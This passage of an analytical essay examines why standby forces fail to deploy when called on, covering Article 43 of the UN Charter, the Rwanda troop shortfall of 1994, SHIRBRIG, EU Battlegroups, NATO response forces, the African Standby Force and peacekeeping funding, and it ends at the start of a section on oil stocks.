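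The Council thus authorized states to use force, but an American-led coalition decided nearly everything else, including who took part and who commanded. A government with a large army has little reason to prefer a special agreement to this arrangement. Smaller contributors lose more under it, because Article 44 gives a say only to states that have promised troops under Article 43, and a state that volunteers troops has no vote unless it sits on the Council.

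### Whether Article 43 is still in force

Levin checks Article 43 against the rules for ending treaties and provisionally concludes that it is still binding, even though nobody has carried it out in eighty years. Most of these rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention was adopted after the Charter and is not retroactive, so here it serves mainly as a guide to customary law.

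States can end a treaty provision by general consent, but there is no sign that UN members have consulted one another about ending the one on special agreements. A treaty duty can also lapse if performance becomes permanently impossible, but great-power rivalry eased in the 1990s, so it has not been permanent. States can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if they did not foresee it. The drafters in 1945 did foresee quarrels among the great powers, which is why they left the agreements for later.

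That leaves desuetude, the idea that a rule can lapse through disuse. In one version, states tacitly agree to drop a rule by acting against it. Levin argues that fifty years of coalitions don't amount to this, because the Council can use coalitions and still negotiate agreements, and because "as soon as possible" gives it some latitude. In the other version, which some scholars reject altogether, a contrary custom replaces the rule. This would require states to ignore Article 43 because they believe it no longer has legal force, and Levin found none that had said so. The point about latitude is rather strained after eighty years. The silence of states is better evidence that the duty survives, since a government that wanted to end it could easily have declared it obsolete.

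So the Council could open negotiations at any time. Levin suggests doing this by a procedural vote, which needs the support of nine members and cannot be vetoed. This may be optimistic, because a permanent member could argue that the question is not procedural, and the vote to settle that can itself be vetoed. The Council would still have to approve each agreement. In 1997 the Council removed the subject from its list of pending business, where it had been since the 1940s.

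### The revival of 1992

Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who became Secretary-General in January 1992, thought the old obstacles had gone. That June he published *An Agenda for Peace*, a report the Council had requested at its first meeting of heads of state and government. He recommended that the Council open negotiations under Article 43 with the support of the Military Staff Committee. He suggested that having forces on call might in itself deter aggressors, but he did not expect to have them soon.

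As an interim measure, he proposed "peace-enforcement units", on-call volunteers from national armies who would restore broken ceasefires. They would carry heavier weapons than peacekeepers and serve under the Secretary-General's command. Governments discussed both ideas in the General Assembly's Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations. Some delegations worried that soldiers in the interim units would have to take sides. Others doubted that states would hold forces on call, or that the Secretary-General's staff could command them. Yet the committee endorsed the more ambitious recommendation, to start talks on Article 43. Endorsing talks was easy because it did not require any state to keep troops ready.

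Russia was the plan's strongest supporter. One writer whom Levin quotes suspected that Moscow hoped to restrain the United States. This is plausible, because forces under special agreements would move only on a Council decision, which Russia could veto. Still, Russia made a fairly concrete offer. In January 1995 Sergei Lavrov, then its representative on the Council, repeated President Yeltsin's statement that Russia was ready to conclude an agreement to provide national contingents. He added that UN armed forces would become realistic if enough other states did the same. The UN Security Council's *3492nd Meeting* (1995) includes his speech, but no matching offer from another permanent member.

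Levin counts at least six states that spoke in favour of Article 43 in this period, but this count slightly overstates the revival. According to UN records, Tanzania spoke in 1986, before the Cold War ended, Italy in 1996 and Cyprus in 1999, so the supporters never formed a group that could have pressed the Council.

In September 1992 President Bush urged countries to train units for peacekeeping and make them available at short notice. Bill Clinton, campaigning against him, suggested a small UN rapid deployment force drawn from earmarked national units. Once Clinton was president, his officials considered a special agreement and decided against it. Scheffer, who worked for the administration, explains that they wanted "to get peacekeeping right first", that military leaders disliked the idea of UN command, and that the Council had not opened negotiations. The last reason is weak, because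 the United States was a permanent member and could have proposed negotiations itself. Clinton's directive of May 1994 rejected a standing UN army and ruled out earmarking American units. Britain did not publicly support special agreements either.

### What a state put on the standby list

A more modest idea from 1992 did go ahead, and in early 1993 a UN planning team began to build the Standby Arrangements System, a register of what each state might provide for peacekeeping. A state could list infantry, police, civilian specialists, equipment or services. The listed people stayed in their own countries and trained to UN guidelines. If the UN asked for them and their government agreed, they were to be available within seven days to four weeks, depending on their function. Units would serve for six months and individuals for a year.

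The system therefore covered readiness in some detail, but it had no automatic trigger for deployment, because each government kept the right to refuse any request. The UN also excluded enforcement from the system, so the listed units could not substitute for the forces provided for in Article 43.

Four UN inspectors found that 41 countries had offered about 72,000 personnel by May 1995 (Abraszewski, Hennes and colleagues, *Military Component of United Nations Peace-keeping Operations*, 1995). According to Scheffer, 44 states had confirmed their willingness to contribute by mid-June, but only 30 had supplied detailed lists. Only ten had sent the cargo volumes and technical data that planners needed, so the UN could not properly work out how many ships or aircraft it would need to move what the other 34 states had offered. Two states, Jordan and Denmark, had signed a memorandum of understanding.

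The United States submitted its list in September 1994, stating that it was for planning and implied no commitment. The list named capabilities such as airlift, sealift, communications and medical support, but no units. Germany did not earmark troops either. The UN most needed the kind of help these two countries could provide because, as Scheffer writes, it had many possible sources of infantry but very few of the technical and expensive capabilities. Washington also cautioned its allies not to promise the UN anything that would weaken their ability to meet their obligations under defence treaties with the United States.

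### Rwanda, May and June 1994

On 6 April 1994 the president of Rwanda died in an attack on his plane. Extremists among the Hutu majority then began to exterminate the Tutsi minority, killing at least half a million people in about a hundred days. A small UN peacekeeping mission, UNAMIR, was already in the country. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten of its Belgian members on 7 April, and Belgium withdrew the rest of its troops. On 21 April the Council cut the mission to 270 people.

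On 29 April Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider, and the next day he began writing to African heads of state for troops. On 17 May the Council authorised a mission of up to 5,500, with orders to help protect civilians. The United Nations' *Letter Dated 19 June 1994 from the Secretary-General* (1994) reported that UNAMIR had 503 people on 18 June: 354 troops, 25 staff officers and 124 observers. Boutros-Ghali's staff had approached more than fifty countries, and the letter listed their offers so far.

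| Country | Offer | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Motorised infantry battalion | None stated; listed as fully equipped |
| Ghana | Mechanised infantry battalion | Unconfirmed; somebody must meet its equipment needs |
| Senegal | Mechanised infantry battalion | Unconfirmed; somebody must equip it fully |
| Zambia | Motorised infantry battalion | Somebody must equip it fully |
| Zimbabwe | Motorised infantry battalion | Somebody must equip it fully |
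| Congo | Infantry company | Somebody must equip it fully |
| Malawi, Mali, Nigeria | One infantry company each | Somebody must meet their equipment needs |
| Italy | One transport aircraft | Not to enter Rwandan airspace |
| Netherlands | One transport aircraft | Not to enter Rwandan airspace |
| Britain | 50 trucks | None stated |
| United States | 50 armoured personnel carriers | None stated |
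| France | 20 million francs | For Senegal, to equip 200 men |

Italy and four countries not in the table had shown interest in sending other support but had not committed to it. Australia was considering a medical company, Canada a communications company, Romania a surgical team, Italy 20 water and fuel trucks, and Russia eight transport helicopters and some heavy cargo aircraft.

Equipment was scarcer than soldiers. The Congressional Research Service estimates that a battalion has between 400 and 1,000 troops, so the five battalions offered could have supplied 2,000 to 5,000, in addition to the troops in the four companies offered. But eight of these nine infantry offers depended on equipment that the contributor did not have. The ninth, from Ethiopia, is also doubtful, because Boutros-Ghali wrote in the same letter that no government able to supply fully trained and equipped units had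 offered any.

Troops could deploy only after their equipment had arrived and they had learned to use it. The first phase of the expansion, bringing the battalion in Kigali, the capital, up to strength, depended on Ghana's confirmation and on armoured vehicles for troops who might never have driven them. Ten vehicles were arriving from the UN mission in Somalia, and the Americans would begin flying their fifty to Uganda on 24 June. Boutros-Ghali hoped to finish this phase in the first week of July. The second phase was supposed to run at the same time, but he could give no date for it because he lacked firm commitments for two infantry battalions, a communications unit and logistics. He had no offers of medical or other support units. He planned to fill some of the gaps by extending a civilian contractor's work from Somalia, and expected that the mission might be unable to do its full job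 for about three months.

To match African troops with Western equipment, the UN had to negotiate with both sides, and it was short of the money that would have made this easier. The Congressional Research Service reports that in July 1994 Boutros-Ghali stopped reimbursing countries for the troops they had lent. By the end of August the UN owed some 70 states about $1 billion. A reserve fund for starting new missions had received less than half of its $150 million target and had lent out almost all of it. A poor country that bought equipment for the Rwanda mission could not count on being repaid soon.

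In his *Supplement to An Agenda for Peace* of January 1995, Boutros-Ghali confirmed that none of the nineteen governments with troops on standby had agreed to join the enlarged mission. The Congressional Research Service and Abraszewski and colleagues repeat the finding. Together with his letter of June, it suggests that the African governments that offered infantry were not part of the standby system.

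In the system's defence, it was barely a year old, and its planning team presented its full proposal to governments only around the time the Council was looking for troops. Governments also had specific reasons to avoid Rwanda, where the killers had deliberately targeted peacekeepers. But the system failed again in late 1994, when the UN looked for troops to secure the refugee camps in Zaire, across the Rwandan border. According to Scheffer, the countries on the list would not send any. A right to refuse is most likely to matter when a mission is dangerous, and the UN had no surplus of volunteers for dangerous missions.

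France volunteered in June 1994 to lead a separate operation, and Boutros-Ghali suggested that the Council accept, on condition that the troops stay until UNAMIR was strong enough to take over. The Council agreed within days. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador, later told the Council that the French had saved thousands of lives. But France had armed and trained the Rwandan army before the genocide, so many people distrusted its motives. When the UN relies on an ad hoc coalition, it depends on whichever capable state has its own reasons to go.

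### A reserve for the Council

On 5 January 1995 AFP reported that Boutros-Ghali was calling for a UN rapid deployment force and had cited Rwanda as proof that standby arrangements guaranteed nothing. In one short paragraph, the *Supplement* proposed that several countries each provide a unit, perhaps of battalion size. The units would be stationed in their home countries but train to the same standard, use compatible radios, exercise together and stay at high readiness as the Council's "strategic reserve" for peacekeeping emergencies.

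He conceded that this would be complicated and expensive, and that its value would depend on how sure the Council could be of getting the troops. The Congressional Research Service took this to mean that governments would give up their right to refuse. If so, he was proposing a call-on right much like Article 43 but only for peacekeeping, though he did not say so outright. He also left open the size of the force, which the Service estimated could range from under 10,000 troops to over 20,000.

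The Council debated the *Supplement* on 18 and 19 January. Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement of mostly developing countries, asked what would count as an emergency and who would decide that one existed. These questions about the trigger mattered to the Movement because most peacekeeping took place on its members' territory, and it feared that a vague answer would threaten their sovereignty. *Special Committee calls for careful study of 'rapid reaction force'* reports that some members of the peacekeeping committee went further that spring and called the use of such a force in internal conflicts unacceptable, a rule that would have kept it out of Rwanda.

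Albright objected to the cost of setting troops aside for a single purpose. By an American rule of thumb, each unit in the field needs a second one preparing to replace it and a third recovering, so a government that promised one battalion might in effect be promising two or three. Scheffer adds that the reserve might get stuck in its first mission for years and be unavailable for the next emergency. The Clinton administration also thought the commitment would reduce its freedom to respond to other crises, which is close to Ridgway's complaint of 1947.

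Some military experts doubted that a ready-made force would save much time. General John Galvin, a former NATO commander, argued that planners had to tailor a force to each operation. Other analysts noted that simple peacekeeping missions usually allow weeks of preparation, and that small advance parties are often enough to start them. Missions that need troops within days tend to be violent. They require heavier units, which take the longest to move, and many governments would not want an on-call force to attempt such missions. This is a serious objection to the force Boutros-Ghali described, although a few well-equipped battalions could have filled most of the gaps in his list for Rwanda.

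Several governments preferred to improve existing arrangements. Nigeria thought that better standby arrangements could shorten delays with fewer problems. Britain suggested that countries with forces at high readiness go in first and hand over to others who needed longer to prepare. In the UN Security Council's *3492nd Meeting (Resumption 1)* (1995), Italy's representative complained of the "huge gap between availability in theory and availability in practice". He then proposed a rapid reaction force that would deploy only with the consent of the participating nations, so governments could still have withheld troops they had promised.

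In April 1995 the Netherlands proposed a standing UN brigade of individually recruited professionals, so that deployment would not depend on national governments agreeing to send troops. The estimated cost was $250 million to $300 million a year, at a time when UN members owed more than four times that in unpaid peacekeeping contributions. Scheffer worried that the Council might use a volunteer force too easily. Having to find the troops themselves makes members consider whether a mission is worth the risk, and he wanted to keep that check.

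The Council responded collectively on 22 February 1995. It said that the "first priority" was to improve the existing standby arrangements, and did not mention the rapid reaction force. To improve these arrangements, Denmark soon suggested a multinational brigade formed by countries whose armies could already work together.

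## Multinational brigades and regional forces, 1996 to 2026

Under the Danish plan, a few countries would jointly supply a whole brigade, from infantry to field hospital, and rehearse together before a crisis. The UN would then not have to match one country's soldiers with another's vehicles, as it had tried to do for Rwanda. Over the next thirty years, the European Union, NATO and the African Union built rapid-response forces on similar lines, and the UN rebuilt its own register.

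| Arrangement | Size | Promised readiness | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIRBRIG, 1996–2009 | 5,000 | Under 15 days | Each member, case by case | Members for preparation, the UN for missions |
| UN rapid deployment level, since 2015 | 14 units, almost 3,000 people | 60 days from the UN's request | The contributing government | The contributor until departure, then all UN members |
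| EU Battlegroups, since 2007 | Two groups of up to 1,500 | 10 to 15 days | EU governments unanimously, then each contributor | Mostly the contributors |
| EU Rapid Deployment Capacity, since 2025 | Up to 5,000 | Differs by unit | As for the Battlegroups | Contributors, with some shared costs |
| NATO Response Force, 2003–2024 | 13,000 to 40,000 | Days to weeks | NATO governments by consensus | Mostly the contributors |
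| Allied Reaction Force, since 2024 | About 10,000 in its first large exercise | Up to 10 days | NATO governments by consensus | Mostly the contributors |
| African Standby Force, planned from 2003 | Five brigades | 15 to 30 days | The African Union or a regional bloc, then each contributor | Contributors, African Union funds and donors |

### A brigade for the UN

Canada had the most detailed plan. The Government of Canada's *Towards a Rapid Reaction Capability for the United Nations* (1995) made 26 recommendations. Most were for the short or medium term, and none of those required a change to the Charter. Its main proposal, the "Vanguard Concept", was a force of up to 5,000 soldiers and civilians whom the UN would assemble from member states once the Security Council had authorised a mission. A new permanent headquarters would plan and prepare for operations in advance. The troops would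 still come through standby arrangements, but these would be improved. The report suggested only further study of a standing group of volunteers, which was close to what the Dutch wanted.

France thought the standby system was too slow. In a paper attached to *Letter dated 18 January 1996 from the Permanent Representative of France* (Dejammet, 1996), the French government noted that the system allowed two months for deployment and proposed adding units that could leave within two to ten days. It renewed an offer to provide up to two contingents of 1,000 troops each in less than two weeks, and added to the offer a planning unit that could leave in 48 hours.

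The Danish plan was the one that governments carried out, as the Multinational Standby High Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG). Koops, who advised the brigade's commander on lessons learned during its last months, recounts its history in *Das Ende der multinationalen UN-Eingreiftruppe (SHIRBRIG)* (2011). The Friends of Rapid Deployment, a group of 26 states, supported faster UN action in principle. Six of them (Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Sweden) founded the brigade with Austria on 15 December 1996. They chose a size of 5,000 soldiers because Roméo Dallaire, the UN commander in Rwanda, and later some independent experts believed that this many well-trained troops could have prevented the genocide there.

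SHIRBRIG had a permanent headquarters near Copenhagen, where up to 20 officers from the member states followed crises, planned operations and developed common training standards. But members expressly kept the right to decide on each deployment, so the brigade was still a standby arrangement. They also kept it outside the UN's chain of command. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose members supplied many of the UN's soldiers, disliked that the brigade's armies were mostly Western and insisted that the brigade must not officially carry the UN's name.

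### Ethiopia, Eritrea and the missing brigade

The brigade became operational in January 2000 and received its first request that year. Ethiopia and Eritrea had agreed in June to stop a two-year border war, and the UN needed a mission to watch the buffer zone between them. SHIRBRIG sent about 1,300 soldiers within 60 days of the request, plus a headquarters and the mission's commander, the Dutch general Patrick Cammaert. An expert seminar at the International Peace Institute later examined how the brigade had served as the framework for the mission's headquarters and the core of its military component. Most of the brigade's troops left in 2001, but Cammaert stayed on.

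Sixty days was four times as long as the founders had promised, though quick by the UN's standards. Koops treats the absence of the other 3,700 soldiers as early proof that members would not keep their word. That seems harsh in this case, because a complete brigade would have exceeded the 4,200 troops and observers the Security Council had authorised for the whole mission.

His complaint fits the later missions better. The UN authorised 15,000 troops for Liberia in 2003 and 10,000 military personnel for southern Sudan in 2005, so both missions were large enough to include a brigade. SHIRBRIG's officers set up the headquarters in Liberia, and 17 of them formed the core of the advance mission in Sudan. They had also produced the planning documents for a mission in Côte d'Ivoire within ten days. In nine years the brigade contributed to six missions, half of those the UN ran in Africa in that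 period, but its members never provided the 5,000 soldiers.

The headquarters was useful partly because governments had to contribute so little to it. Sending 17 staff officers is a small decision for a defence ministry, but sending a battalion may need a vote in parliament, and soldiers will probably die if the mission goes badly.

### Why SHIRBRIG closed

By 2008 the brigade had 23 members and observers, but the Nordic countries, including Denmark, were pressing to close it. On 20 November the steering committee voted, with one member against, to dissolve the brigade on 30 June 2009. In a public explanation issued by the Danish Ministry of Defence (2008), the members cited changes in peacekeeping, the UN's evolving needs and their "other pressing operational commitments". They concluded that other forums could now support the UN better.

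The members did have other commitments. Many had troops in Afghanistan or Iraq, and the 16 that belonged to the EU had also promised soldiers for its new Battlegroups. A government that has listed the same battalion with three organisations can send it to only one of them when they ask for troops.

The brigade had also lost the support of its main user, the UN. Koops reports that from 2005 the UN's peacekeeping department treated SHIRBRIG's planners more as competitors than as helpers. Austria had proposed a permanent liaison officer in the department as early as 1999, but most members repeatedly refused because they feared their own diplomats in New York would lose influence. So the members had neither given the UN a firm right to the troops nor involved it enough in the planning for it to want to keep the headquarters.

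### Who was on call for Goma

The EU's defence ministers approved the Battlegroups in 2004. According to Finabel (2024), which promotes cooperation between European armies, each had up to 1,500 troops, and two were always on standby, in six-month rotations. They were to be ready to act within fifteen days of a decision by member governments in the Council of the EU, and could operate for up to four months if resupplied.

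The EU Battlegroups were modelled on an operation for which no country had committed troops in advance. In June 2003, at the UN's request, France led an EU force to Bunia, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where militias were killing civilians. The first soldiers arrived about a week after the Security Council authorised the force, which handed over to the UN that September. The Battlegroups were meant to make this kind of help available without depending on France.

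In the autumn of 2008 the UN asked for almost the same thing in the same part of the Congo. Rebels under Laurent Nkunda had routed the Congolese army and reached the edge of Goma, the main city of North Kivu province. The UN already had about 17,000 peacekeepers in the country, but only a small share were near the city. On 20 November the Security Council authorised some 3,000 more. They would take months to arrive, so in early December Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked the EU for a force to serve in the meantime.

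A British Battlegroup and a German-led one were on call until the end of the year, but neither government wanted to deploy its troops. Britain was fighting in Afghanistan, still had troops in Iraq, and argued that the UN should first make better use of the peacekeepers it had. Germany had led an EU force in the Congo during the 2006 elections and did not want another mission there. Belgium, the former colonial power, favoured a European force. France held the EU's presidency, but President Sarkozy preferred to use African troops, and French soldiers already made up the largest part of an EU force in Chad.

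Under EU rules, the governments that sent troops would have paid most of the bill. A common fund called Athena covered shared costs such as the operation's headquarters, but Britain or Germany would have had to pay for its own soldiers, on a mission it thought unwise, because the request came during its six-month rotation. Both also had a reason to wait, since the duty would pass to others on 1 January.

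The EU let the request lapse without formally refusing it. In January 2009 Rwanda, which had backed Nkunda, arrested him and sent troops into the Congo with the Congolese government's agreement, and the threat to Goma receded. The crisis Ban described might therefore have eased before a Battlegroup arrived. But nobody knew that in December, and the British argument about redeploying UN troops was reasonable only if the UN could move them quickly without exposing the places they left.

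Nearly the same thing happened in late 2013, when the Central African Republic was collapsing and a British-led Battlegroup was on duty. Britain was again unwilling to send it. The EU took months to raise a separate force of several hundred soldiers for the capital, Bangui.

### The Rapid Deployment Capacity

EU governments have since corrected some of the practical faults. In 2017 they agreed to permanently share the cost of transporting a Battlegroup to its operation. The European Peace Facility, an EU fund outside the ordinary budget, replaced Athena in 2021. In 2022 the governments decided to build a larger Rapid Deployment Capacity around the Battlegroups. EEAS's *European Union Rapid Deployment Capacity* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service, describes modified Battlegroups with longer standby periods. Planners can add other national units, airlift, medical teams, satellite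 communications and cyber defence to them according to the mission. An EU headquarters in Brussels is ready to run the operation. Eurocorps' *European Battle Group* describes Eurocorps as the force headquarters for 2025, on alert to mobilise within ten days for operations up to 6,000 kilometres from Brussels.

The EU declared the capacity operational on 20 May 2025, with up to 5,000 troops for tasks from evacuation to peace enforcement (EEAS, *Common Security and Defence Policy*, 2025). The troops had been ready earlier in the year, but governments needed months to agree on the framework for using them, according to Army Recognition's *EU declares its rapid reaction force operational for international crisis response*.

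EU governments must still agree unanimously to launch an operation. A government that dislikes the operation can abstain instead of blocking it, and no government can make another send soldiers. The new headquarters and shared transport costs would have helped in 2008, but they would not have given Britain or Germany a reason to send troops to Goma. The EU does not appear to have used the capacity in a crisis.

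### NATO sends a battalion to Romania

NATO's governments also decide by consensus and leave most costs to the countries that provide the troops. They agreed in 2002 to create the NATO Response Force, a rotating pool of land, sea and air units, and declared it fully operational in November 2006 with about 25,000 personnel. Within a year they had to scale it down because members with soldiers in Afghanistan could not provide enough units for the rotation. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, they enlarged the force to about 40,000 personnel and added a spearhead brigade, parts of which could move within two or three days.

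On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, NATO's leaders announced that they were using the force for collective defence for the first time. France led the spearhead brigade that year. Its first soldiers landed in Romania within days, and Belgian troops joined them to form a battalion that soon became the core of a longer-term NATO presence there.

NATO's thirty governments agreed in about a day, while the EU's 27 could not agree in a month under much the same decision rule. The NATO governments had a stronger interest in the outcome, because Romania is a member that borders Ukraine and the others had already promised by treaty to defend it. The troops went to a friendly country with good airfields, to deter an attack rather than to stand between armies that were already fighting. NATO's commander also had defence plans prepared for the region, whereas in 2008 the EU would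 have had to plan its operation almost from the beginning.

France, the country on call, also wanted to go. President Macron had offered in January to send French troops to Romania under NATO command, before NATO activated the Response Force. American soldiers had moved to Romania from Germany in early February without the force being activated. France would probably have sent the battalion anyway, though perhaps a little later and without the spearhead's prepared headquarters. NATO sent only a small part of the 40,000 troops, so the episode does not show what would have happened if it had needed the rest.

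Making countries pay for their own units is evidently not enough by itself to stop a deployment, although it makes a reluctant government more reluctant. In October 2005 an earthquake in northern Pakistan killed more than 70,000 people. NATO flew in almost 3,500 tons of supplies and sent about 1,000 engineers and support staff and 200 medical personnel, many of them from the Response Force. Pakistan was as distant from most members' interests as the Congo, and the countries on the rota resented having to pay. NATO's secretary general, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, compared the rota to a lottery in which the winners lose money. But the countries still sent their units, for three winter months. The mission was popular, Pakistan had asked for it, and the engineers did not expect to be shot at.

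NATO's Allied Reaction Force replaced the Response Force on 1 July 2024. It is part of a wider scheme in which members assign named units to regional defence plans. Under this scheme, up to 100,000 troops are meant to be ready within ten days, and another 200,000 within thirty. In early 2025 about 10,000 personnel from nine countries practised deploying the force to Romania, Bulgaria and Greece. Assigning units to particular regions should make members' commitments easier to plan for and harder to abandon. But members must still agree before NATO uses the force, and its best-documented activity so far is training.

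### Africa's five brigades

The African Union took SHIRBRIG as an explicit model. In 2003 its members decided to form an African Standby Force of five regional brigades, able to intervene in an escalating conflict within 15 to 30 days. Koops describes how SHIRBRIG's officers helped write the African force's concepts and run its exercises, particularly in East Africa.

The design improved on the European forces by denying any single government a veto over intervention. The African Union's founding treaty allows it to intervene in a member state without that state's consent in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and its assembly can decide to do so by a two-thirds majority. But the soldiers belong to national armies, and the regional blocs that organise the brigades have their own politics, so a vote at the African Union does not by itself deploy any troops.

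The force was due to be ready by 2010 but was still not ready in 2012, when armed groups overran northern Mali. French troops intervened there in January 2013, before the African mission could deploy properly. The African Union then added a second scheme, under which willing states would volunteer troops for immediate use. It declared the standby force fully operational in 2016, after an exercise in South Africa with more than 5,000 participants.

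That declaration did not guarantee that a force would deploy, as the 2023 crisis in Niger showed. After soldiers overthrew Niger's president that July, the West African bloc ECOWAS threatened to restore him and ordered its standby force to activate, but the force never deployed. Nigeria, which would have had to supply much of the force, was divided, and its Senate refused to back an invasion. Mali and Burkina Faso promised to defend the coup leaders.

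In December 2025 ECOWAS responded within hours to a coup attempt in Benin. Soldiers tried to overthrow President Patrice Talon, his government asked for help, and Nigerian aircraft and troops intervened the same day. ECOWAS announced that it was sending elements of its standby force from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone. A quick response was easier because Benin's elected government was still in power and Nigeria borders Benin. The standby system probably contributed little to the speed, since Nigeria acted first and the intervention was labelled a regional one afterwards.

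Southern Africa has used its regional force for longer missions, with mixed results. When insurgents threatened northern Mozambique in 2021, the regional bloc, SADC, debated for months. Rwanda sent about 1,000 soldiers under its own agreement with Mozambique, and they arrived before the main SADC contingents. SADC also sent troops to the eastern Congo. That mission lasted from December 2023 to April 2025 and received limited support from UN peacekeepers, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of the recommendations of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2025). SADC withdrew after rebels captured Goma, which the EU had declined to protect in 2008.

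Money limits all of these forces. Contributors rely on the African Union's own fund, European donors and what they can afford themselves. In resolution 2719 of December 2023, the Security Council also allowed UN members' compulsory contributions to cover up to 75 percent of a mission's budget. But according to a United Nations report on the resolution, the Council agreed only to consider African requests case by case. The first candidate was the mission in Somalia, but American opposition kept the Council from applying the resolution there in 2025. A country that lists a battalion with the African Standby Force therefore can't know who would pay for it.

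### The UN's sixty-day units

In 2015 the UN replaced its standby list of the 1990s with a new register, the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System. The United Nations' *What we do* describes its four levels. A state first registers a unit. The unit moves to the second level, with an estimated readiness of 180 days, if UN inspectors visit and find that it meets their standards. It reaches the third, with an estimate of 120 days, once its equipment and personnel lists match UN requirements. At the fourth, the rapid deployment level, the government pledges to deploy the unit within 60 days of a formal invitation, and the UN verifies that the people and equipment are there. These inspections are a clear improvement on the sketchy offers of 1995.

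France had called the same sixty-day delay too long in 1996. Comparing it with the EU's fifteen days is a little unfair, because the EU starts counting after its governments have decided, while the UN starts when it makes its request. A week-long UN workshop for contributors and mission staff showed how much has to happen after a request. Participants simulated a full deployment and studied a real one, a military hospital that Pakistan sent to the Central African Republic.

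Every unit deployed to UN peacekeeping since 2019 has come from the register, which is now the normal route into a mission, but most of these units were not on sixty days' notice. The UN has deployed 13 units in all from the rapid deployment level. In the period covered by the Secretary-General's report of October 2025, 17 units were available at this level and one left for a mission.

The reserve is also thin. The United Nations' *Uniformed Capability Requirements Paper June 2026* (2026) reports that the UN had chosen an infantry battalion from the register for its mission in the Congo, and that the rapid deployment level would then have important gaps in infantry and tactical aviation. Armed helicopters were in short supply overall. In its discussion of police, the paper adds that 89 percent of current pledges came from English-speaking states, while two of the major missions work in French.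 States must also confirm their pledges for each yearly cycle, the latest of which began on 1 July 2026, so a government that has lost interest can let its pledge lapse.

### What the cash shortage does to a promise

The UN pays governments $1,448 a month for each soldier or police officer they send, and pays separately for working equipment. For a battalion of 850, that is about $1.2 million a month, excluding equipment. If the payments come half a year late, the contributor must cover more than $7 million itself, which matters a good deal to the poorer countries that supply most peacekeepers.

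In October 2025 the shortage went beyond late payment, as the newsletter casquebleu explains in *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained*. The United States did not intend to pay more than half of what it would owe for the year. The UN normally bridges a gap by borrowing between missions, drawing on a reserve fund or paying contributors later, but all three methods depend on the missing contributions eventually arriving. The Secretary-General therefore ordered missions to cut spending by 15 percent and, because salaries and fuel are hard to cut quickly, to send home about a quarter of their troops and police.

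According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke*, the UN entered 2026 without a cash reserve and was soon about $2.07 billion short against a peacekeeping budget of $5.26 billion. The paper attributes the shortfall to the two largest contributors, which had not paid in full and on time even though, as permanent members of the Security Council, they vote on whether to send missions.

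Pakistan's ambassador to the UN warned in February 2026 that declining funds and shrinking missions could weaken standby arrangements and rapid deployment units, according to The News' *UN liquidity crisis undermining peace missions worldwide, warns Pakistan*. Pakistan is one of the largest contributors and has an interest in being paid, but the warning is plausible. Keeping a unit at sixty days' notice means maintaining vehicles and holding back trained people, and a government has little reason to bear that expense when the UN is sending units home. The UN still sets aside $40 million of its reserve fund for starting or expanding missions, and according to casquebleu it has never needed more than that for this purpose at one time. The fund could pay to start a new mission, but the following months would need other funding.

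### The training defence

Supporters of these forces often answer that they are worth having even if they are never deployed, because soldiers from different countries learn to work together and armies adopt common standards. The EU justifies its exercises this way. EEAS's *LIVEX26* (2026) describes one in Zaragoza, Spain, in May and June 2026, for which 2,500 soldiers from 13 countries were due to travel across Europe and practise operating under the Brussels headquarters. It was the fourth live exercise for the Rapid Deployment Capacity and involved half as many soldiers as the capacity is supposed to provide.

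SHIRBRIG is the best evidence for the argument. In 2009 the head of UN peacekeeping, Alain Le Roy, called its contribution in Ethiopia and Eritrea very efficient and highly qualified, and Koops credits the common training and the permanent planning staff. Le Roy's praise may partly reflect politeness, since he was answering a questionnaire from an organisation about to close. The Dutch, Canadian and Danish soldiers who went also came from well-equipped armies and would probably have done well without the brigade. The effect on the headquarters is more credible, because its officers worked together every day and repeatedly produced plans that the UN used.

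A standby date can also force changes that an ordinary exercise would not. Sweden led its first Nordic Battlegroup in 2008 and used the preparations to turn part of its territorial defence army into units that could serve abroad. The group had to be complete by 1 January, so the army could not keep putting off buying equipment or recruiting specialists.

Yet governments did little to preserve what they learned, which is hard to explain if learning was the main purpose. In 2004 the Council of the EU recommended that states belonging to both the EU and SHIRBRIG use the brigade's experience in building the Battlegroups, but the states did not follow this up. When the brigade closed, its members ordered a full review of its lessons but assigned one junior outside researcher to help the headquarters with it. Only two of the 23 members and observers returned the questionnaire. Battlegroups have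 a similar problem on a smaller scale. A multinational group that has trained together for a year or more breaks up after its turn on standby, and the next one starts with different people.

Governments could also hold most of these exercises without promising the troops to anybody. The promise adds a deadline, but it ties up the units for months and may mislead those who rely on it. Ban Ki-moon sent his 2008 request to an organisation that had advertised two forces, ready in about two weeks, for this kind of emergency. He spent December finding out that they weren't available, however well they had trained.

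## Oil stocks, nuclear assistance, disaster teams and pandemic funds

The governments that kept their Battlegroups at home in 2008 had soldiers' lives to consider. Sending oil, radiation specialists or money is much safer, so promises to do so should be easier to keep. Governments have kept some of these promises, though often late or only in part.

| Arrangement | What is promised | Trigger | Who decides on delivery | Who pays |
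|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil stocks, since 1974 | Stocks worth 90 days of net imports | A severe supply disruption, judged case by case | Member governments together, then each for its own stocks | States or companies for storage, buyers for the oil |
| Nuclear Assistance Convention, 1986 | A prompt answer to any request | A request from the affected state | Each government asked | Settled case by case |
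| EU Civil Protection Pool, since 2014 | Registered national teams and equipment | A request through the EU's emergency centre | The contributing government | The contributor, with EU subsidies |
| rescEU, since 2019 | Aircraft, supplies and teams that member states host | A request that national help and the pool cannot meet | The European Commission | Mostly the EU |
| Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, 2017–2021 | Up to $425 million of insurance, plus some cash | For the insurance, a formula based on deaths, spread, time and growth | An outside firm applying the formula | Donors for premiums, investors for the payout |
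| Pandemic Agreement, 2025, not in force | A target of 20 percent of vaccine, drug and test production | A pandemic emergency declared by the head of the WHO | Manufacturers, under contracts | Manufacturers for donated products, buyers for the rest |

### Ninety days of oil

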